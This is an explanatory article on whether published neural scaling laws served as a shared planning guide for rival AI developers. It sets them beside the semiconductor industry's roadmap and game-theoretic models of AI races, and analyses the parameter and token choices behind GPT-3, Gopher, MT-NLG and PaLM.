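# Published neural scaling laws as a shared planning guide for rival AI developers

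## What a scaling law predicts and what rivals could plan from it

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a neural network's error to the resources used to train it. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, those resources are the size of the model, the amount of text it learns from and the computing power used. Researchers at OpenAI published the best-known set of these formulas in January 2020, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a corrected set in 2022. Anyone could read both papers, so rival companies with enough money could all estimate how much a larger training run would reduce a model's error before paying for it.

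The scaling law formulas predict something narrower than the conclusions people have drawn from them, which are that progress in AI became foreseeable and that rival laboratories began to plan alike because they were reading the same curves.

### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word. In the OpenAI paper *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) split 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. D is the number of tokens a model processes in training.

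In pretraining, the long and expensive first phase, the model guesses the next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the true token would get a slightly higher probability next time. These numbers are the parameters, and their count is N in the formulas. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

Cross-entropy loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. To calculate it, developers take the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next, drop the minus sign, and average the results over a large body of text kept out of training. A perfect predictor would score zero. At a loss of 3.0, the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 5% (e^-3), which is as good as narrowing the choice to 20 equally likely tokens.

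Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). N and D are enough to estimate it. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the product to a sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much as that, so another four. Six operations for each parameter and each token give

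C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan and colleagues leave the computation that relates the tokens in a passage to one another out of the formula, because it is small in large models. Regulators also measure training in FLOP. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an official example with 3.8 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens and 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the formula. The example is below the European Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which it treats a model that can generate language as "general-purpose".

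### Eleven per cent for ten times the compute

Since C depends on the product of N and D, a developer can spend the same budget on a large model and little text, or on a smaller model and more text. One split gives the lowest loss, and training at that split is compute-optimal. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) attaches the same condition to the whole subject: improvement is smooth when parameters, data and compute grow "in the correct ratios". (The correct ratio is what DeepMind revised in 2022.)

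Along the best split, loss falls as a power of compute. Kaplan and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.050, and *The Race to Efficiency* (2025) takes 0.048 as typical of large language models. At 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^-0.05, or 0.891, a fall of about 11%. The next fall of 11% needs ten times as much again, and so on. Starting from a loss of 3.0, a round number chosen for the arithmetic, the purchases look like this:

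| Training compute | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.00 | 5.0% |
| 10× | 2.67 | 6.9% |
| 100× | 2.38 | 9.2% |
| 1,000× | 2.12 | 12.0% |
| 10,000× | 1.89 | 15.1% |

Halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times as much compute. These returns are very poor by most standards, but they are also very regular. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lie on a straight line that anyone can extend.

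The line cannot continue forever, because some of what people write is unpredictable even in principle, so loss has a floor above zero. Kaplan and colleagues accept that their curve must flatten at some point. Other versions of the law include the floor explicitly, as L = E + K·C^-κ, where E is the irreducible part, K a constant and κ the exponent. In that form, only the excess above E shrinks by a constant factor each time C doubles, and the total loss falls by a smaller proportion.

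### From a fitted curve to a purchase

To use such a curve, a developer trains a series of small models on small budgets, measures their losses, fits the line, and extends it to the budget it has in mind. It then decides whether the predicted loss is worth the price. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million. With chip prices and methods unchanged, reducing the loss by another 11% would cost $5 billion.

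*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), written from inside Anthropic, one of the companies that make these decisions, describes several uses for scaling laws besides forecasting. A developer can check whether a design change still helps as models grow, and drop it if it doesn't. If a large model performs worse than the law predicts, it probably has a bug. A developer can also compare a competitor's published result with its own curve to work out how much of the difference is due to size alone. More generally, the paper argues that the laws "de-risk" investment because a developer can roughly predict the return on a known sum, whereas most speculative research needs an open-ended sum and has no predictable result.

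In their own worked example, they asked language models of increasing size to predict how people would rate films, with no special training for the task. The typical error fell smoothly from 1.06 for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest, against 0.82 for the best specialised system. If the trend continued, a language model would match the specialised system at 800 trillion parameters, about 1,500 times the size of the largest dense language model that any company had announced by then. Nobody should build a model that large to recommend films, so a scaling law can also be a reason not to spend more.

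According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), an earlier survey of the literature found that scaling-law estimates were hard to reproduce and that those from small models were unreliable. In the paper's own experiments, however, rigorous tuning revealed the scaling pattern even at a few million parameters, though extrapolating from that size still requires care. Reliable prediction therefore depends partly on skill in running small experiments, which a published formula does not supply.

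A rival also can't simply copy the constants in the equations. Kaplan and colleagues warn that these depend on the vocabulary and on how the text is tokenized, and have no fundamental meaning. A competitor with different data has to fit its own curve. It could still learn from the paper the curve's general shape, its rough slope, and that fitting such a curve works at all. The shared guide was therefore mostly a method, plus some confidence that using it would be worthwhile.

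Developers almost certainly use scaling laws to plan. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which has co-authors at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, notes that developers plan the FLOP of a training run carefully, for technical and financial reasons. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, describes the laws as central to the leading laboratories' strategies. The closest thing to an official view comes from a report by Bengio and colleagues, which drew on more than 100 experts, with nominees from over 30 countries. They write that many developers and investors treat scaling laws as "useful empirical guidance" and that this guidance informs major investment decisions. They also describe the laws as regularities that could break down beyond the range anyone has tested. They name no decision that a scaling law settled, so the passage is good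 evidence that the practice is common but little evidence of how much it changed what any one company did.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Three claims often appear together: that loss is predictable, that abilities are predictable, and that rivals therefore move at the same time. Even careful writers blur them. In the same passage, Bengio and colleagues describe a predictable gain in "performance" across tasks such as code generation, but in the main chapter they warn that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably.

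**Loss.** The right way to test whether loss is predictable is for a developer to commit to a forecast before the run, for a budget far beyond those of the models in the fit, and then compare it with the measured result. Several developers should be able to do this, and their failures should be on record along with their successes. A good fit to old data is weaker evidence, because whoever fitted the line had already seen the points. Still, predictable loss is the best supported of the claims. Bengio and colleagues report that the relationship has held across six orders of magnitude of model size.

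A scaling law predicts loss, which is an average over all the text, and any one skill accounts for only a tiny part of it. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to climate and weather, since a seasonal average can be steady while single days vary widely. Their clearest example is three-digit addition, which GPT-3-type models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got right less than 1% of the time, a 13-billion-parameter model 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. Lower loss does go with better scores on average across many tasks. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, concludes that a laboratory paying for a record-size model is "buying a mystery box", because it can be confident of getting something valuable but can say little about what that will be. Showing that abilities are predictable would require forecasts that name the task, the score and the amount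 of compute before training, and that are right more often than simple guesses from past trends.

Measurements of a model's loss cannot establish that published scaling laws serve as a shared planning guide for rival companies. A scaling law relates compute to loss but does not predict when a developer will reach a given level of either. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) likewise notes that the classical law takes compute as given and leaves open how long it would take to supply.

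The dates come from budgets and chips. Korinek separates the two. The compute behind the leading models doubled every six months, which is a 16-fold rise in two years. Chips became about twice as efficient over two years. The remaining factor of eight was money, with spending on compute almost tripling each year. At that combined pace a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, so a developer on the trend gets its 11% every 20 months. Had budgets stayed flat while chips improved, the same 11% would have taken more than six and a half years. The exponent is 0.05 in both cases. (Bengio and colleagues give a slightly faster recent pace, about five times more compute a year, which brings the wait down to 17 months.)

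To arrive together, then, rivals need similar budgets and similar access to chips at about the same time, as well as a common curve. Suppose one developer has a tenth of the leader's compute and otherwise identical methods. On the historical trend it is 20 months behind, but its loss is only 12% higher. A curve this flat makes competitors with very unequal compute look close together, whether or not anyone publishes it. The effect of the regularity is therefore easy to confuse with the effect of its publication.

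A cluster of similar models is not specific enough to show that publishing scaling laws had an effect. Stronger evidence would be a planning document that used a published curve to set the size of a training run, or a change in the ratio of parameters to tokens at several companies soon after a paper recommended it. If publication had an effect, the gaps between comparable models should also have narrowed once the laws were public, by more than budgets and chip deliveries explain, and perhaps widened again when the leading laboratories stopped disclosing their methods. Ganguli and colleagues observed a burst of GPT-3-sized models about a year after GPT-3 and took it as a sign of strong economic and prestige incentives, but they did not test that explanation against others.

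The other explanations are that developers buy from the same chip suppliers, that staff carry methods between employers, that secrets leak, and that competitors copy products after release. Staff certainly moved. Kaplan and four of his nine co-authors on the OpenAI paper co-wrote the Anthropic paper with Ganguli and others two years later.

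## Why a public forecast might synchronize rivals: the chip industry's roadmap and models of races

The best-documented case of competitors planning from one public forecast comes from the chip industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and forecast that this would continue for ten more years. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. Engineers called the forecast Moore's law. From the early 1990s until 2016, industry committees turned it into timetables that listed dimensions and costs for each coming generation of chips.

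### From a trend to a timetable

No chipmaker could follow Moore's law on its own, because smaller components need new materials and manufacturing machines that other companies make. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2022) traces the roadmaps to this dependence. Moore, who had co-founded Intel in 1968, and his closest associates promoted the law to the rest of the industry, then set up the national and international roadmaps to fix the direction and pace of innovation for everyone. Lécuyer also concludes that their handling of the roadmaps helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s, so the shared guide favored one of the rivals who used it.

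In *International Technology Roadmaps*, Spencer and Seidel (2004) describe the early versions. Both worked at SEMATECH, a consortium of American chipmakers and the US government, and Seidel chaired one of the working groups. About 20 planners from companies that would later join SEMATECH started with a series of workshops in 1987. In 1991, nearly 100 people from companies, universities and the federal government met to ask whether American factories could make chips with 0.12-micron features by 2000, roughly one generation ahead of forecasts. (A micron is a thousandth of a millimetre.) They decided it was feasible, but many in the industry doubted that moving faster would pay for itself. The Semiconductor Industry Association then brought about 200 people to Irving, Texas, in November 1992 to write a 15-year plan, with Moore as general chair. Almost 300 attended the meeting to revise it in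 1994.

Garcia (1997), in *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping*, lists what such a plan contains: performance targets for the whole industry, the alternative technologies and milestones for reaching them, and a common path for research. The main targets looked like this:

| Year | Smallest feature, 1992 plan (microns) | Smallest feature, 1994 plan (microns) | Memory chip capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
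| 1992 | 0.50 | – | 16 million |
| 1995 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 64 million |
| 1998 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 256 million |
| 2001 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1 billion |
| 2004 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 4 billion |
| 2007 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 16 billion |
| 2010 | – | 0.07 | 64 billion |

Most steps in the chip industry's roadmap make the smallest features about 30% narrower, which halves each component's area. In 1994, many experts doubted that chip complexity could keep quadrupling every three years, but nobody could agree on a formula for slowing down, so the coordinating committee kept the old rate.

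The 1992 plan also divided the cost of processing a wafer, the disc of silicon that a factory cuts into chips, among the steps involved. It allotted 35% to lithography, which prints the circuit pattern. The target for 1995 was $3.90 per square centimetre, so a company that sold lithography machines could work out that its customers wanted lithography to cost no more than about $1.37 per square centimetre.

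Spencer and Seidel report that many organizations drew up development plans from the roadmap, and that the US government used it to help set research funding. SEMATECH adopted it as its strategic plan. The 1992 workshop concluded that investment was out of balance between manufacturing and other areas, such as design, testing and packaging, and this influenced SEMATECH's board to start work in those other areas in 1993. The general statements about AI developers and scaling laws lack this kind of direct evidence.

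Organizations and companies from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined the American committee in 1997, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS*, and the first international edition followed in 1998. Rivals sat on the committee together, and the 2005 edition of the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* lists Paolo Gargini of Intel and Bob Doering among its American members. Doering worked for Texas Instruments, according to the National Research Council's *Productivity Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* (2004).

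According to the Japanese text of the 1999 edition, from the industry association JEITA, the roadmap's working groups started from a master table and used it to find targets that contradicted each other. A year in the table normally meant the year in which shipments of a chip passed 10,000 units. The text describes the table as synchronizing the groups, but these were groups of specialists whose work had to fit together, such as those in lithography and packaging, and the table did not require competing chipmakers to launch at the same time.

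The roadmap's last edition came out in 2016, when only a few companies were still building leading-edge factories. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems replaced it.

### Whether the roadmap set the pace

The Computer History Museum, in *"Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits*, calls Moore's prediction a self-fulfilling prophecy. According to Mollick (2006), this is supposed to work because companies use the law to set production goals, and meeting those goals makes the law look more valid. He adds that such praise seems out of place given the law's actual performance. There is some reason to agree with him, because the rate kept changing, and a prediction is easier to fulfil when people keep adjusting it. Moore had components doubling every year and later every two years, while the 1994 roadmap had them quadrupling every three years, which is a doubling every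 18 months.

The dates offer a better test. Spencer and Seidel say that productivity had already risen by 25 to 30% a year for nearly three decades before the roadmap, and that the 1992 targets simply extended historical trends. The committees had scheduled a new generation every three years, but around the end of the 1990s chipmakers moved to a two-year cycle. At that pace, the 15-year plan of 1992 would take only ten years. The committee also changed the dates between the 1997 edition and the 1998 update.

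Chipmakers got ahead of the timetable, possibly because a company that knew its competitors were planning for 2001 had a good reason to be ready in 1999. But strong demand or better tools could have caused the same acceleration without any roadmap, and the dates can't distinguish between these explanations. Nor did putting a faster schedule on paper make companies follow it when they doubted the economics. The 1991 proposal called for 0.18-micron features in 1998 and 0.12-micron features in 2000, but a year later the industry's plan put them in 2001 and 2004 (although the two plans did not define their years in quite the same way).

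The case for a real effect is stronger between chipmakers and their suppliers. New lithography machines take years to develop, so the planners of 1987 had to choose quickly if they wanted 0.35-micron chips by 1993. A supplier who has to start years ahead needs a date and a specification, and the roadmap gave both. It was often wrong about the method. The early planners listed X-ray machines as an option for 0.35 microns. They did not foresee that the industry would extend an existing optical method that far, a decision it made only in 1994. Spencer and Seidel admit that roadmaps are out of date as soon as they are written.

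### *Racing to the Precipice*: what teams do when they know more

Demand, suppliers and budgets all moved together in the chip industry, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of information. A formal model can hold the other factors fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to create the first powerful AI, in which teams can gain speed by giving up safety. The model measures the risk of a disaster, so it is more relevant to how a shared forecast affects rivals' behaviour than to when they reach powerful AI.

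Each of n teams has a capability, x, which is a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is x − s, so taking precautions lowers it, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability decides the race and cutting corners on safety gains little, because safety can change a score by at most one point.

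The model assumes a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. The safety levels at equilibrium depend on what the teams know.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. On the other side, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. Gain and loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

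s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1, so less capable teams take more risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's choice depends only on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. It chooses s = Δ/e, up to 1, so a leader with a very small lead takes almost no precautions.

For two teams with maximum enmity (e = 1), the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

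| Importance of capability (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information. When teams know only their own capability, the winner takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. The chance of that falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ as μ grows. When capabilities are public, one close competitor is enough to make the leader take large risks, and the chance of having one falls only in proportion to 1/μ.

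Even in this model, public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 1, the risk is 56% if teams know only their own capability and 42% if they know everyone's. In every case, though, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own.

### When the leader can lose

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of this set-up, for two states instead of n teams, but drop the assumption that the best score always wins. They write k for a state's capability minus its safety, and make the chance that state i beats state j

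exp(m·kᵢ) / [exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)].

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 40. In the limit as m goes to infinity, the leader always wins and the model becomes the one Armstrong and colleagues solved.

The two papers disagree about races between bitter rivals. Armstrong and colleagues find that with maximum enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is never safer than private knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this depends on m. In their main example (enmity 0.9, μ = 1.44), public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6 and safer when m is below that. They disagree because Armstrong and colleagues assume that the higher score always wins. If luck matters, cutting corners no longer guarantees victory over a close rival, so rivals who can see each other's capabilities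 quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability respond much less, because they were never reacting to one visible competitor.

Secrecy does not help much at the other extreme of this example either. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for infinite m give a risk of about 49% whether or not the states know each other's capabilities.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical cases. In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own rapidly. By 1961 the Americans had 40 such missiles and the Soviets had 4. This fits the model's prediction that a state takes more risk if it wrongly thinks it is weak. But Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their cases to show the mechanism, so the cases don't test the model.

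### What these models leave out

A scaling law helps a developer estimate how good a model it can train with its own budget. To predict how good a competitor's next model will be, the developer also needs to know the competitor's budget, data and methods.

Armstrong and colleagues discuss nearly the same situation in a footnote. AI researchers in 2013, they write, knew their resources but not how hard the problem was, so they were in effect ignorant of their own capability. In these terms, a published scaling law moves teams from knowing no one's capability towards knowing their own. For the two bitter rivals in the table, with μ = 2, that step raises the risk from zero to 33%. If a competitor's spending on chips is also public, a reader can combine it with the curve to roughly estimate the competitor's position too.

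A scaling law might also change m, the decisiveness of the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when people understand clearly how resources turn into success. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed, and the United States greatly increased its funding. Scaling laws could have a similar effect on AI, but only if the developer with the lower loss reliably wins the race, which the laws don't establish.

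Neither model includes timing, which is the larger gap for the question of synchronization. Capabilities and budgets are fixed, every team is in the race from the beginning, and no team can wait or spend more. Emery-Xu and colleagues list the fixed budgets and fixed entry as limits of their work, along with the assumption that both sides know the same unchanging m. Yet a public estimate of the return on compute would most plausibly affect a race by persuading a company to enter or to bring forward a large training run, and the models leave out both choices. The formulas can only describe what follows once more teams have entered. For example, with no information, μ = 2 and maximum enmity, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60%. Both models also assume a single winner, whereas AI developers sell competing products side by side.

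*The IAEA Solution* models something closer to publication, since the leader shares discoveries with the laggard. In return, the laggard promises to stay away from one kind of technology, whereas OpenAI and DeepMind published their scaling laws without asking readers for anything.

### How far the chip comparison carries over

Each of the two best-known scaling laws came from researchers at a single company, and competitors did not meet to agree on them. A chipmaker on the roadmap committee could see its rivals accept the same targets, while a reader of a scaling paper knows only that rivals can read it too. This difference weakens the comparison somewhat but does not invalidate it, because the industry association gave the 1992 and 1994 roadmaps away free around the world, including to foreign companies that had no part in writing them.

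The lack of dates matters far more. The chip roadmap set a year for every target, but a scaling law gives none, so two developers could agree completely on the law and still plan for very different years. In Lu's equation from *The Race to Efficiency*, with an exponent of 0.048 and constant electrical power, loss takes about 20 years to fall by 32% if computing efficiency doubles every two years, and about six years if it doubles every six months. Lu describes Moore's law as a coordination device for the chip industry and notes that AI has no single accepted pace. One measure of training efficiency in image recognition doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, while the price of running a language model at the level of GPT-3.5 halved about four times a year between late 2022 and late 2024.

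Belief in Moore's law could also help make it true in a way that belief in a scaling law can't. Chips got denser because people worked to make them denser, and companies funded that work partly because they believed in the trend. A scaling law's exponent does not depend on belief, since a larger, well-run training run would lower the loss anyway. Belief can affect only how much companies spend, so any self-fulfilling prophecy in AI would have to show up in their budgets.

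Scaling laws also contain no specification for suppliers. Machine makers could learn from the chip roadmap what their customers would need and when. A chip designer can learn from a scaling law that developers may want more compute, but not how much they will order or when. If several developers wait for the same new processor, the supplier's delivery date, not the scaling law, synchronizes their training runs.

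## 2017 to 2021: the first laws and the 300-billion-token models

### Baidu's learning curves

Researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, published scaling laws for neural networks two years before OpenAI did. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues measured how error falls with more training data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The experiments took about 50 years of computing time on GPUs, the chips that train most neural networks. The team shuffled a large dataset and cut it into subsets, each about twice the size of the one before. For each subset they searched for the model that learned best from it, then scored all the models on the same held-out data.

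Error fell as a power of the amount of data in all four fields. The measured exponents mostly lay between 0.07 and 0.35, below the 0.5 or 1 that many theoretical studies had predicted. Models that predict the next word were at the bottom of the range, with an exponent of 0.066, so ten times as much text lowers their loss by 14%, and halving the loss would take about 39,000 times as much. A better network design lowered the error at every data size but did not increase the exponent.

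Hestness and colleagues also suggested that developers use these curves to project how much computing power a given accuracy would need, and thought chip designers could use them to predict their customers' needs. But the curves related error to data rather than to compute, so a developer could not use them to decide how to divide a fixed budget between a larger model and more text.

In the paper, the best model size grew roughly as D^0.7, where D is the amount of training text, so ten times the text needed only about five times the parameters. OpenAI's advice in 2020 was to increase parameters faster than text, although that advice was for a different problem, reaching the lowest loss on a fixed amount of compute.

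### OpenAI's three laws

Kaplan and colleagues worked mainly with transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the parameters that only look up tokens and their positions. The training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. Dario Amodei, who guided the project, had earlier led work on Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system. Hestness and colleagues cite that system's errors as another example of a power law in data, so the idea may have reached OpenAI through Amodei as much as through a paper.

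The paper gives one law for each resource, on the assumption that the other resources are plentiful:

- Parameters: L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076
- Tokens: L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095
- Compute, split in the best way: L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

Here C is in petaflop/s-days, a unit of 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Ten times as many parameters lower the loss by 16%, and ten times as many tokens lower it by 20%. Ten times the compute lowers it by only 11%, because the extra compute is used for both more parameters and more tokens.

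Most other design choices hardly mattered. The ratio of a network's width to its depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. This made the laws easy for outsiders to use, because they could ignore most of the design and concentrate on size, text and compute.

To find the best split, Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss during training as a sum of two terms:

L = (6.5 × 10^13 / N)^0.077 + (2.1 × 10^3 / S)^0.76

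S is the number of training steps, or adjustments to the parameters, corrected for the amount of text in each step. The first term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the second is the loss due to stopping training early. Ten times as many steps shrink the second term by 83%, whereas ten times as many parameters shrink the first by only 16%. Training longer therefore soon stops helping much, because most of the loss that remains is in the first term. The formula implies that a developer should build a very large model and stop training well before it has learned all it can.

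In the measured optimum, parameters grow as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore use about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the tokens, which reduces the number of tokens per parameter by about two-thirds. DeepMind showed in 2022 that following this advice meant training models on far too little text. The advice was wrong partly because OpenAI's runs had all used the same training schedule.

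The advice also affected how long a larger model would take to train. Nearly all the extra tokens went into bigger batches, a batch being the text a model processes between two adjustments. With ten times the compute, batch size grows by a factor of 1.7 and the number of adjustments by only 7%. Many chips can work on one batch at once, so a company that could buy enough of them could train a much larger model without taking much longer.

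### GPT-3 as a test of the law

OpenAI described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), published in May 2020, four months after the scaling paper. All ten people who wrote the scaling paper are among the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors. The GPT-3 paper traces the growth of transformer language models from 100 million parameters to 17 billion and cites the smooth trend in loss as evidence that larger models would keep improving. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. The researchers also hoped that a larger model would be better at picking up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which the scaling law did not predict.

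Kaplan and colleagues' largest model would have used about 14 petaflop/s-days of compute at their usual settings. GPT-3 used about 3,640, roughly 270 times as much, so it tested the law far outside the range of the original fit. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and found that the power law continued for two more orders of magnitude with only small deviations.

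The January formula agrees well with the results for the new models. It gives a loss of 1.76 for GPT-3's compute, and the line through the new models gives 1.73. Some of that agreement must be luck, because OpenAI had changed the training text and the constants in these formulas depend on the text. The exponent is a fairer comparison, and it barely changed, from 0.050 in January to 0.048 for the new models. OpenAI had published the formula before it reported the result, which is close to a proper forecast, although it had not named a target for GPT-3 and the same people made and tested the prediction.

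Gwern, an independent writer with no laboratory, made the next forecast in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020, since revised). He extended the GPT-3 line by another factor of 1,000 in compute and got a loss of about 1.24, but he says he doesn't know what a model with that loss could do. He also claims that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but he uses base-2 logarithms for the first figure and natural logarithms for the second. In natural logarithms GPT-2's loss is 2.3, so the fall was about a quarter.

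### The models that rivals built

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists five of the largest dense transformers, which are models that use every parameter to process every token. The table adds PaLM, which Google announced the same year. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives PaLM's size as 540 billion parameters and its training compute as 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies about 770 billion training tokens under C ≈ 6ND.

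The last column takes GPT-3 as the starting point and shows how OpenAI's exponents would have split each developer's compute.

| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Parameters / tokens by OpenAI's exponents (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | 137 | 168 | 1.2 | 96 / 240 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 175 / 300 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 | 300 | 1.7 | 177 / 301 |
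| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 | 300 | 1.1 | 247 / 341 |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 | 270 | 0.5 | 364 / 393 |
| PaLM | Google | 540 | about 770 | 1.4 | about 790 / 525 |

Every model in the table has fewer than two tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that DeepMind should have used Gopher's compute to train a model a quarter of the size on four times as much text, or about 17 tokens per parameter.

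The size of this error is good evidence that the developers drew on a common source. If several developers had all found the best ratio, each could have done so through its own experiments. They are less likely to have all missed it so widely, and in the same direction, without having read or copied the same thing.

It isn't conclusive, because researchers can also repeat a mistake independently. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a 2022 study of another type of model kept the number of training tokens fixed, as OpenAI had, and may therefore have misjudged the benefits of its designs. They also picked the five models in their list to argue that the field was training models on too little text, so the list is not a neutral sample.

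LaMDA may not fit the pattern. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gives its training set as 674 billion tokens, four times the figure in the table. That would be 4.9 tokens per parameter, which is still low but well above GPT-3's ratio.

### Following the law or copying GPT-3

Microsoft and Nvidia had 2.7 times GPT-3's compute for MT-NLG, so by OpenAI's exponents they should have used about 393 billion tokens. They used fewer than GPT-3 had, and *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes 270 billion as the targeted number, so the run did not simply end early. Google did the opposite with PaLM, using about 250 billion fewer parameters than the exponents suggest and much more text. Jurassic-1 is so close to GPT-3 in size that its size doesn't show whether its developers followed the law or copied GPT-3.

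Gopher is the most informative case, because DeepMind described the whole family. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) trained six models, from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. OpenAI had used the same number of tokens for all eight GPT-3 models. Under OpenAI's exponents, tokens should grow as the parameter count raised to the power 0.37, so if 300 billion tokens was right for the largest Gopher model, the smallest needed only about 12 billion.

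DeepMind wasn't short of text, either. Its dataset, MassiveText, contained about 2.35 trillion tokens, and Gopher was trained on 12.8% of them. Keeping the number of training tokens constant lets researchers compare models that differ only in size, but the choice of 300 billion is explained by GPT-3, which was also trained on that many.

Hoffmann and colleagues write that many developers settled on about 300 billion tokens by following both the OpenAI scaling paper and GPT-3's training setup. Several of them had worked on Gopher, so they were in a good position to know this about DeepMind, but for the other companies it is an inference from the numbers. The two influences together fit those numbers better than the scaling law alone does. The scaling paper gave developers a reason to put most of their extra compute into model size, and a cautious team could reuse GPT-3's settings because they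 were known to work. A company about to spend millions of dollars on a single run had good reason to stay close to the only run of that size known to have succeeded.

Companies could not easily check their progress against OpenAI's curve. Comparing MT-NLG's loss with OpenAI's line for GPT-3, for example, means little because MT-NLG's developers and OpenAI measured loss on different text. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* reports that MT-NLG finished training with a loss of 1.85, which is worse than the 1.73 on OpenAI's line, even though MT-NLG had 2.7 times the compute of GPT-3.

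### Google's mixture-of-experts models

Google also built much larger models with a different design, called mixture-of-experts. In these models, a small router sends each token to only a few of many sub-networks, the "experts", so most of the parameters are unused for any given token. Google's Switch Transformer and GLaM, both from 2021, had about 1.7 trillion and 1.2 trillion parameters. Rae and colleagues note that such models reach these sizes with more modest compute budgets. The formula C ≈ 6ND does not apply to their full parameter counts, and OpenAI's laws, which came from dense models, did not cover how many experts to use.

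These models don't show that Google's researchers rejected the scaling law, because they could have accepted that size lowers loss and looked for a way to add parameters with less compute. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern says he thinks Google Brain, then one of the company's research groups, worked on mixtures of experts mostly because it expected to use them in products such as Google Translate, though he was guessing from outside. In either case, Google was one of the companies best able to copy GPT-3, and it put much of its effort into another design while also training LaMDA and PaLM as dense models. The common recipe therefore describes the large dense models in the table better than it describes their developers' whole strategy.

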